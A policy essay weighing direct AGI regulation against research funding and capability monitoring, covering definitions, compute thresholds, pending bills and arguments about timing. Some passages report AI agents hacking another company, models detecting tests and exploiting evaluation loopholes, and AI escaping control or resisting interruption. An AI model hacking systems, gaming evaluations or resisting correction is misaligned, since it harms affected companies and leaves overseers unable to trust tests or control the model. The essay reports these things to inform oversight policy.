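# Should governments regulate AGI directly, or only fund research and monitor capability thresholds?

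## The question and the options open to governments

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as a capable person across the full range of cognitive tasks. People have debated what governments should do about it for at least a decade. Some have long argued that AGI is too speculative to write rules for, so governments should fund research, watch for signs that AGI is near, and otherwise leave the matter to experts in companies, universities and professional bodies. Others want governments to regulate the leading developers now, or to ban the most powerful systems.

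Events in 2026 have made this question more pressing. That summer, AI agents (software that carries out tasks without constant human direction) from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. In September Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and several other industry leaders agreed. President Donald Trump replied that the idea of AI destroying the world was a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

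### What the terms mean

AGI has no settled definition in research or in law. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, general knowledge and long-term memory storage, and adapt psychological tests designed for people to measure them. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, and the researchers warn that a system could reach 90 per cent overall and still have a form of amnesia. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores are more useful for illustrating the method than for describing current AI.

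*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues note that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. A legal duty that began "when a developer reaches AGI" would therefore begin at very different times depending on which definition the legislature chose.

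Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human cognitive ability in most or all fields. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, covers AI that surpasses people across most fields and also AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An earlier summary of the bill, which WLRN quotes, used "match or exceed" instead of "surpass". That wording would ban AGI itself, because it includes AI that only matches human performance. A British bill defines superintelligence by the danger a system poses instead of comparing it with people. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* reports that the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security by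 neutralising or circumventing the human authorities.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Most proposals for regulation apply to frontier models, whose existence, unlike AGI's, is not in doubt. Officials and researchers assess these models through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, gives them computer-security tasks of graded difficulty. Success on its apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

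Evaluations make possible capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which some response should begin. For example, under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if its hacking and related abilities reach a certain level on a classified benchmark, according to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

A compute threshold uses the amount of computation that went into training as a stand-in for ability. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the total at roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) multiplied by each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would thus need about

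6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

The Sanders and Casar bill sets its compute threshold at 10²⁵ and would cover this model. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and would not. A developer can calculate how much computation a model will use before training starts, but can't test its capabilities until there is something to test. However, better training methods yield the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. Sanders and Casar would let a cabinet secretary adjust their threshold every year, while Hawley and Blumenthal would require a vote of Congress to change theirs.

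AGI may also be the wrong milestone for governments to wait for. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems able to engineer a pandemic pathogen, attack critical infrastructure, or carry out AI research without humans.

### The options, from least to most intrusive

Governments have roughly eight options, which they can combine.

1. They can rely on existing law. Executive Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computer systems, which the National Law Review counts among its main provisions.
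2. They can fund research. By 2018 European Union bodies and their industry partners had committed over 3 billion euros to research on AI and robotics, according to Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. That sum was for the technology at large; a government can also pay specifically for work on its safety.
3. They can monitor, which means collecting information on AI capabilities without any power to forbid. UK AISI examines models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes.
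4. They can require disclosure. A California law, AB 2013, obliges developers to publish summaries of their training data, as Saxena (2026) notes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.
5. They can require outside audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would make developers of frontier models submit to review by independent verification organisations. These are private bodies that the government would license to assess AI companies.
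6. They can set binding standards. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a means of suspending them or shutting them down.
7. They can license. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.
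8. They can ban. The British bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems.

A government that only funds research and monitors capabilities goes no further than voluntary testing. Direct regulation begins with binding standards, because they limit how a company may build or release a model. Disclosure and audit duties fall between the two. A company cannot legally refuse them as it can a voluntary test, but they only require it to provide information. A developer that truthfully reports an alarming test result has met its duty to disclose and may still release the model unless another rule prevents it.

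Monitoring that depends on companies' consent can be fragile. The Indian Express recounts September news reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Britain had no law it could use to insist on access. In October, its minister announced that testing of the latest models was under way.

In practice, the middle ground overlaps with direct regulation. An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and legislators are often tempted to attach consequences to what the auditor finds. WLRN reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Hawley and Blumenthal describe their bill as a programme for gathering data, but it makes participation a condition of deployment. Requiring a test before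 deployment regulates release, even if no one has yet decided what would count as failing.

### Who holds which position

A 2016 White House report took the view that AGI was too speculative to regulate, concluding that distant worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. Some academics gave similar advice for different reasons. Everitt and colleagues cite some who feared that regulation would limit the gains from AI and wanted more public money for safety research. They also cite Seth Baum, who thought rules could backfire by prompting researchers to look for ways around them. He preferred measures that make researchers want to build safe AI, such as social norms or funders who need safe products themselves.

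*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, proposes that governments regulate lightly for now and build their capacity to act. Governments would gather reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, and write definitions that officials can update faster than a statute can be amended. The main argument is that competent institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late. Winter and Bullock call the burden on companies "negligible", which is easier to accept for whistleblower protection than for the mandatory government testing they also recommend.

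Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would regulate frontier developers now. The Department of Energy would test advanced models for dangers such as loss of human control, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Part of the industry wants something similar. In June 2026 OpenAI called for a binding national framework, with mandatory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes this position to business interests as well as safety concerns, since compulsory review would favour large, well-funded companies over cheaper rivals.

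A bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. Sanders argues that a system smarter than people could escape human control. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Critics say that slowing American developers would weaken the United States against its competitors.

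Trump comes closest to the last position, which leaves oversight to private experts under light public supervision. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he has encouraged "self-policing" and that in September he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors assess safety. The FRONTIER Act also relies on private assessors, but it places them under a licensing authority and backs them with a stop power. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. If she is right, it will also get harder for auditors who depend on a company's goodwill.

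### Three claims inside one position

The case for only funding research and monitoring capabilities combines the claims that AGI is remote or unknowable, that people will see it coming, and that experts outside government will handle it.

Governments lose little by waiting if AGI is remote, but if nobody can know when it will arrive, it may be close, and they have reason to prepare. Everitt and colleagues compare the situation to that of a city that puts up earthquake-safe buildings although an earthquake is fairly unlikely. Philosophical arguments, formal models, expert surveys, forecasts and the measured pace of progress all bear on whether AGI is remote and whether its timing can be known.

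Capability measurements and the record of government monitoring both bear on whether people will see AGI coming. Warning signs can fail, as one early suggestion shows. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2017 argument that AI with a conceptual command of language would indicate that AGI was near, but chatbots have since made fluent language commonplace and people still dispute whether the sign has appeared. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. The warning must also come early enough for a government to act.

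Assessing the claim about outside experts requires historical evidence on how scientists and engineers policed earlier technologies, what publicly funded safety research has produced, and how AI companies have behaved so far. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and add that most such efforts remain voluntary. This count does not show whether the companies will follow their frameworks when doing so is expensive.

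If AGI is decades away, mistakes about warning signs and experts do little harm for now, because there is time to correct them. If it is near, the case for only funding research and monitoring depends on timely warning or on the experts. Even refuting all three claims would not show that direct regulation works. Evidence for that has to come from actual laws and bills. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

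### Where governments stand in December 2026

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 asks developers to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release and rules out mandatory licensing, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Congress has not enacted any of the bills described above. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, though her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trump could still veto whatever passes. California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws. The European Union already regulates directly through its AI Act of 2024, which places binding duties on developers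 of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The United Kingdom tests models by agreement and has no comprehensive AI law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The bill to ban superintelligence there lacks government backing. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found that his plans included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports.

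## The argument that AGI is too speculative to regulate

Since 2010, officials, think tanks, law professors and campaigners have each made part of the argument that AGI is too speculative to regulate, but no single text makes all of it.

1. AGI is at least decades away, if it is possible at all.
2. Until then, good policy is almost the same whether or not the fears about AGI are justified.
3. Nobody can put a number on the risk, so governments should not treat it as a known danger.
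4. Nobody can define AGI precisely enough for a law.
5. Rules would fail at home and hand the lead to hostile states.
6. Talk of AGI draws attention away from the harm that existing AI does.

The conclusion is that governments should only fund research and monitor capabilities, and leave the rest to outside experts.

People who hold one of these claims often reject another, so refuting one does little to weaken the others. John McGinnis, a law professor who argued that regulation would fail, thought AGI could well arrive within decades. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, considers most talk of AGI marketing but objects to governments leaving AI companies alone.

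### Remoteness

The first two claims appear together in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Obama White House published in October 2016. The Council, which coordinates US science policy, saw a "broad chasm" between general AI and the narrow systems of the day, which played games or labelled images. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus among private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. The covering letter called its arrival within 20 years "very unlikely".

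The Council had two reasons. First, AI researchers had a record of being too optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. Second, each use of narrow AI seemed to need its own method, and decades of attempts to extend narrow systems into general ones had made little progress.

The Council's technical reason is weaker now that a single language model can write software, translate and answer questions about medicine. This does not prove that AGI is near, but anyone who still thinks it is remote needs a different reason. The Council's forecast has ten years left to run, but later surveys of experts are a better guide to when AGI might arrive than a judgement from 2016.

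The Council argued that governments should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies whether or not fears of a distant danger are justified. In its view, they should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI, which would build the skills to handle worse ones. They should also pay for research on longer-term risks and monitor the field, for which researchers had suggested some milestones. On this view, concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", and governments don't need to settle when AGI will arrive.

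Some regulation would be useful even if AGI never came. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a collection by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, includes excerpts from comments that organisations sent to the White House. In one, Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reported that most researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence. He still suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could keep control of them, and gave high-speed financial trading as an example of the danger.

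The claim fails when the right precautions depend on whether the fears are justified. The Council wanted existing regulators to adapt their rules as AI entered the products they already covered, such as cars and drones. Those regulators mostly act once a product reaches customers or the public road, but a system that could escape its developer's control might do damage earlier, during training or internal testing. Only a government that took this danger seriously would want rules on development. Even the Council's research advice depends on the fears to some extent. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed in his submission that researchers study how to stop an algorithm from resisting human interruption. A government sure that AI would never resist interruption would have less reason to fund that work.

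The claim also fails when precautions take longer to build than the warning lasts. Suppose a testing agency needs six years to recruit staff and develop reliable methods, but clear signs of AGI appear only two years in advance. A government that waits for those signs will be unprepared for the first four years after AGI arrives. In a *Wired* interview quoted by MIRI, President Obama imagined AGI approaching over "three decades, five decades", so that later generations would see it coming. That much notice would eliminate the gap, but the policy would then depend on a forecast after all. Acting early also has drawbacks, including the risk of locking in bad rules.

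Winter and Bullock's proposal to regulate lightly while building the capacity to act resembles the Council's approach but puts more weight on preparation time. Doubts about AGI itself also continue. The AI Now Institute cites a 2025 AAAI survey in which 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That result applies only to current approaches, and a new method could make it irrelevant. President Trump's "hoax" remark goes further than the Council ever did, since the Council thought it prudent to pay some attention to harmful superintelligence.

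### Risks that nobody can quantify

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, made a different argument in the same 2016 consultation. In the excerpt that MIRI published, he said it was unclear whether a runaway malevolent AI was possible in the real world. Without "any quantifiable risk", he wrote, officials should avoid alarming language that presents a speculative danger as a known one. He thought doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and school debating clubs, and that government could help by promoting consumer education and working with developers, academics and non-profit specialists.

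This standard has some merit. People can imagine an unlimited number of catastrophes, and a government that acted on each of them would stop a great deal of useful work. Asking for evidence first is one way to choose among them. Hagemann was also mainly objecting to how officials talked, which is a more modest point than saying they should pass no laws.

The gap in this argument against regulation is that a risk nobody can measure could be large as well as small. Hagemann also held benefits to a looser standard than risks. He described the gains from advanced AI as "potentially profound" and listed better screening for autism and more personalised medicine, without putting a probability on any of them. If speculative benefits count in favour of leaving AI alone, speculative harms should count against doing so.

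Part of the risk has also become easier to measure. UK AISI, for example, now counts how many hacking tasks of a given difficulty a model completes. Hagemann's objection therefore has much less force against rules on AI-assisted hacking. It still applies to claims about extinction, because these counts do not give the probability of a catastrophe, which remains a matter of judgement.

The US Chamber of Commerce made a more basic objection in its submission, attributing fears of rogue AI to a mistaken belief that machines could become sentient and acquire a will of their own. This addresses only the fear that a machine would hate people. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, also warned against attributing human motives to machines, but he recognized that a system indifferent to human welfare could cause harm by solving a problem in a damaging way. He thought programmers could fix indifference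 more easily than malice. Whether they can is a technical question that doesn't depend on whether machines are sentient.

### Defining AGI in law

A law has to tell people what it covers. Schuett (2019), in *A Legal Definition of AI*, lists five requirements for a legal definition and concludes that no definition of "artificial intelligence" meets them. Some definitions cover pocket calculators, because a calculator achieves goals. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by exchanging text, leaves out self-driving cars and would be impractical for a court to run in every case.

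AGI is a narrower term than AI, but it has much the same problems. The table applies Schuett's requirements to a law that regulated "AGI" by name.

| Requirement | What it demands | How "AGI" fares |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusiveness | The definition covers what needs regulation and nothing else | It misses a narrow system that can design a pathogen, and covers a general system that is harmless |
| Precision | Every system is clearly inside or outside | Generality comes in degrees, and no agreed score marks the boundary |
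| Comprehensiveness | People without expert knowledge can, at least in principle, tell whether the law applies | The everyday idea is simple, but companies and researchers use the word in different ways |
| Practicability | Courts and companies can decide with little effort, using information they normally have | Someone would have to test the system on the full range of cognitive tasks |
| Permanence | Legislators do not have to keep updating it | The human standard is stable, but the tests for it wear out as models improve |

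The first three requirements have legal force in at least some places. Schuett traces inclusiveness to the EU principle of proportionality, under which a law may go no further than its purpose requires. Precision and comprehensiveness come from the EU principle of legal certainty and from the American vagueness doctrine, under which a criminal law is invalid if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. A law that threatened prison for "building AGI" without defining the term would be open to challenge for vagueness.

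AGI's speculative nature is a good reason to keep the term out of the operative part of a law, but a weak reason not to regulate the systems that worry people. Schuett recommends that legislators decide which risk they want to reduce, identify the property of a system that causes it, and define that property precisely. If the risk is that a model will help unskilled people break into computer networks, the relevant property is hacking ability. The law can define that as success on a stated set of tasks, without anyone having to decide whether the model is generally intelligent.

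Schuett advises combining two to four such elements, because almost any one alone would cover too much. A rule might apply to general-purpose models that were trained with more than a stated amount of computation and can complete the hacking tasks. Legislators can also define whom the law covers, for example developers that spend more than a certain sum on training, which officials could check in a company's accounts. Schuett suggests putting a broad definition in the statute and a more specific one in administrative rules, which officials can update without new legislation.

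Schuett prefers to define a rule's scope by use, such as medical diagnosis or driving, because most of the danger comes from how people use a system. But a general-purpose model has no single use, so legislators have to rely heavily on capabilities, and Schuett warns that capability definitions will always cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. How much this matters depends on what the law requires. Covering a few harmless models by mistake does little harm if developers only have to send test results to an agency, but it could delay useful products for months if they have to wait for a licence.

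The vagueness of AGI is also a problem for people who want governments to monitor it instead of regulating it. An agency told to watch for AGI needs to know what counts as AGI, just as a court does. The AI Now Institute similarly accuses the industry of measuring progress towards AGI with narrow tests that suit the companies. The sensible approach is for both monitoring and regulation to target specific capabilities. Once testers can define a dangerous ability well enough to monitor it, legislators can use the same definition in a rule.

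### Foreign rivals and unenforceable rules

The claim that regulation is futile does not depend on AGI being speculative. McGinnis, who made that claim, thought that "strong AI", meaning machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving, was "quite plausible". He accepted that thinking could take place in a computer as well as in a brain. He expected computer hardware to match the brain's capacity between 2025 and 2030 if chips kept improving at their usual rate, and he thought software would keep improving too.

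McGinnis was replying to Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted people to abandon research that could lead to strong AI. McGinnis argued that no version of Joy's proposal would work. If the United States gave up AI alone, hostile states would have more reason to develop it, because computing power is central to modern weapons. A worldwide treaty would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament and would be even harder to verify. Building a bomb takes large facilities and a few known technologies, whereas strong AI has many possible routes, which McGinnis thought researchers could pursue "in a garage". For the same reason, he doubted that a country could enforce a ban on its own residents.

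Joy had also suggested that scientists take an oath not to do dangerous AI research. McGinnis replied that many would refuse, that governments would overrule those who swore it, that money would tempt the rest, and that nobody can predict which discoveries will matter. These are good objections, and the one about money applies equally to the hope that experts outside government will police themselves.

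He proposed instead that the government fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not use its independence to endanger people. Officials did not know enough to specify what a friendly system must do, or even to set the terms of a prize for building one. He therefore suggested research grants modelled on those of the US National Institutes of Health, with panels of computer and cognitive scientists choosing the projects. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. Friendly AI that kept a lead in computing power could then help people guard against more dangerous kinds.

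The cost of leading AI research has undermined both halves of this argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites estimates of more than $100 million for training a single leading model and describes data centres that cost billions. Officials can find a data centre far more easily than a garage, and a small public grant programme cannot keep a lead in computing power over companies with budgets on that scale. Grants could still produce safety techniques, but companies could ignore them unless the law required their use, customers asked for it, or the companies themselves thought it worthwhile.

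McGinnis was partly right about enforcement, because older capabilities become cheap. Abiri reports that the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-3, an OpenAI system from 2020, fell from $4.6 million to $450,000 in two years. Regulating the largest developers can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability and give others time to prepare, but it cannot permanently keep that capability from smaller groups. McGinnis was also arguing against giving up AI or regulating it heavily. His argument applies much less to safety tests, audits or incident reports, which let a company keep building.

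McGinnis extended his argument to lighter rules a few years later. In Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, written after Elon Musk urged state governors to set up regulators for AI, he treated government direction of AI as "much the same thing" as slowing it down. He feared that China, with more data and more science students, would take the lead and gain a military advantage. He still wanted grants for friendly AI, and he also proposed green cards for foreign computer scientists.

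This is now the most popular of the six claims. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri collects similar statements from Vice President J.D. Vance, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and proposed a voluntary partnership with federal agencies in return for relief from 781 state bills. By June 2026 the company was calling for mandatory federal testing.

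Others still make the original argument. In May 2026, as Trump prepared an order on AI safety, Pethokoukis (2026), who writes a pro-growth newsletter, asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company had released the first powerful chatbot in 2022 while American firms were a year or two behind. In July, *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* (Swanson, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, argued that two powerful new Chinese models should jolt Americans out of their "fashionable AI fears". Swanson thinks competition is often the best regulation and that a partnership between government and the largest AI companies is the greater threat.

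Abiri replies that giving up regulation to win a race makes sense only if the lead would last, the rules would slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first would add more security than careless deployment takes away.

The evidence against a lasting lead is fairly strong. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.26 per cent in January 2024 to 1.70 per cent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Ideas spread through published models, leaks and researchers who change jobs. Some of the narrowing may reflect the tests, because scores bunch together near the top as models master a test. Still, Swanson's alarm about the two Chinese models suggests that China remained close behind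 in mid-2026.

The investment gap has since grown. R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese figure, and partly credits light American internet law. But the comparison cannot separate the law's effect from that of America's larger capital markets and established technology companies. Abiri's figures for 2024 also show that more investment does not guarantee a lasting technical lead.

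Abiri is less convincing on the burden that rules impose. He says that firms in a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision raised 15 per cent more funding, but firms apply to join, and the ones that do may be stronger to begin with. He also notes that the median time for approving a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months by 2012. Yet a ten-month wait before every new AI model would be a serious delay in an industry that replaces its best models several times a year. His examples show that well-designed rules can place little burden on firms, but not that licensing would.

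China's own behaviour is better evidence. Since 2023 it has required security assessments and filings for AI services offered to the public. Abiri reports that regulators held back a chatbot from Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, for about six months, although most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. Wu (*Techno-Federalism*, 2025) also finds that China and the United States both regulate AI, with Chinese local governments and American states playing large parts. American developers are therefore racing against Chinese rivals that are also regulated. However, Chinese rules concentrate on political content, and Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from the 2023 draft to help its developers. This evidence therefore doesn't show that China would match an American limit on dangerous capabilities.

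Whether a country needs its rivals to match its rules depends on the danger. Requiring American companies to secure their models against theft or misuse protects Americans whatever China does. But a Chinese system that escaped human control could harm Americans even if every American developer had followed strict rules. Domestic regulation reduces only part of that risk, and reducing the rest requires an international agreement.

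McGinnis considered such an agreement hopeless. But in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue on AI, and the American side also announced a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments are still far from accepting limits. Abiri observes that the Bletchley Declaration, which countries signed at a British summit on AI safety in 2023, committed them to little more than meeting again. Still, the dialogue makes it harder to argue that cooperation is impossible and therefore not worth trying.

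### Attention and present harms

The last claim comes mostly from critics of the AI industry. The AI Now Institute argues that companies use the promise of AGI to attract investment and to make the current course of AI look inevitable. It says this gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's work and public services. The Institute thinks the focus on AGI also changes who counts as an expert. Nurses know how a hospital works and parents know what facial recognition would mean in their children's school, but they have little standing in a debate about superhuman machines.

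The Institute blames both people who warn of catastrophe and those who promise miracles for describing AI as enormously powerful. Such descriptions help companies sell AI and encourage governments to treat it as a weapon that China must not obtain. The Institute recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the United States spent a billion dollars, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed to meet even its own goals. Funding therefore carries risks too, because governments can waste money on speculative technology as easily as they can write bad rules for it.

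If the Institute is right, governments should regulate the AI that people already use. The objection therefore counts only against rules that apply exclusively to AGI. It does not support a policy of just funding research and monitoring capabilities, and on this point it conflicts with the 2016 White House report, even though both express doubt that AGI is close.

Many proposed rules do not depend on predictions about AGI. Protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents and auditing developers can expose discrimination or fraud as well as dangerous capabilities. Some frontier systems have also already caused harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A rule against releasing or running systems that do this would address a present problem, even if its supporters were also thinking about later ones.

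Legislatures have limited attention, though, and they do make trades. In 2025, OpenAI proposed to cooperate voluntarily on national security in exchange for relief from state AI bills, the kind of trade that worries the Institute. Google wanted federal law to override state laws that affect frontier models. A legislature that accepted such a bargain could end up with a programme for testing the most advanced systems but fewer protections against ordinary ones. It can avoid this by passing frontier rules without cancelling other laws in return.

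## Waiting or acting early: reasoning about rules under uncertainty

People who agree that advanced AI could be dangerous still disagree about when governments should act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why timing is hard. While a technology is young, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what effects it will have. Once the effects are clear, companies have invested in the technology and people rely on it, so changing course is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

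Few people in 1900 foresaw that cars would cause smog, and by the time it was obvious, whole cities depended on driving. AI may leave governments less time between the early stage, when harms are hard to foresee, and the later one, when society depends on the technology. Winter and Bullock observe that earlier transformative technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to widespread use, whereas AI capabilities advance within months.

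Only funding research and monitoring capabilities makes sense if acting too early does more lasting damage than acting too late, but the dilemma leaves open which mistake is worse.

### How early rules can lock in mistakes

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wants governments to hold back even though he thinks very powerful AI is coming. In September 2025 he told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that superintelligence had an 80 to 90 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. But he thinks nobody yet knows enough about the technology or its economics to govern it. Early rules narrow later choices, and he worries they could bring about the outcome they were meant to prevent.

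Legislators might write rules for the wrong danger. Ball worries less about AI that escapes human control than about concentrated power, such as an AI company worth $50 trillion. Models that anyone can download might keep such a company in check, and rules against rogue AI could make those models hard to release. He admits that releasing them might be a terrible idea.

Governments might also choose the wrong tool. Ball expects compute thresholds to become outdated and would rather regulate companies than individual models. Winter and Bullock give the example of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base version that apparently cost less than $6 million to train. That figure covers only the final training run, so costs fell less than it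 suggests. Still, if the governor had not vetoed SB 1047, California would have needed a new law to change the $100 million threshold.

A third mistake would be to create the wrong institution, for example a regulator that AI companies come to control.

Some failed rules do little damage. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping. Personal computers soon made the law mostly obsolete. The lock-in argument is much stronger against licences and bans, which can block useful products, than against reporting duties. Ball's positions fit this distinction. He opposed SB 1047, but in 2025, after new "reasoning" models impressed him, he supported its successor, SB 53, which mainly requires frontier developers to publish their safety policies.

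Deregulation can lock in mistakes too. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Winter and Bullock argue that the ban would have been hard to undo, since Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

### What waiting can make irreversible

Governments that wait may also lose the ability to act. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI later. Barnett considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

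One of the five is the release of a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, no government can retrieve every copy. Keeping the model secret only partly solves the problem, because a developer that deleted it could not prove to other countries that no copies remained.

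Better training methods also reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would, after two years, take about 10²⁵ at the slow rate and about 3 × 10²² at the fast one. A government could keep lowering its compute threshold for some years at the slow rate, but at the fast rate dangerous training would soon fit on computers too small and too numerous to inspect.

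Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so a government might recognise one only after passing it. He therefore recommends acting before the signals are clear. His ratings are judgements, and they concern one demanding goal, an internationally verified limit on training. A government that only wants developers to report their test results, or to pay for the harm they cause, would lose less by waiting.

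Ball and Barnett both appeal to irreversibility but reach opposite conclusions. To choose between them, a government has to weigh the harm from unnecessary rules against the chance that, if it waits, its rules will come too late.

### A worked example

Suppose early rules cost c, in delays, paperwork and lost products. AI has probability p of being dangerous and causing harm H, and good rules would prevent a share r of that harm. If AI is dangerous, a government that waits has probability s of receiving a warning in time to act. Assume that rules adopted after a timely warning cost the same and work as well as early ones.

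| What happens | Probability | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 1 − p | c | 0 |
| Danger, with a timely warning | ps | c + (1 − r)H | c + (1 − r)H |
| Danger, without a timely warning | p(1 − s) | c + (1 − r)H | H |

If the warning comes in time, the two policies cost the same. Acting now wastes c if there is no danger, and saves rH − c if there is danger but no timely warning. It is therefore the better policy when

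p(1 − s)(rH − c) > (1 − p)c.

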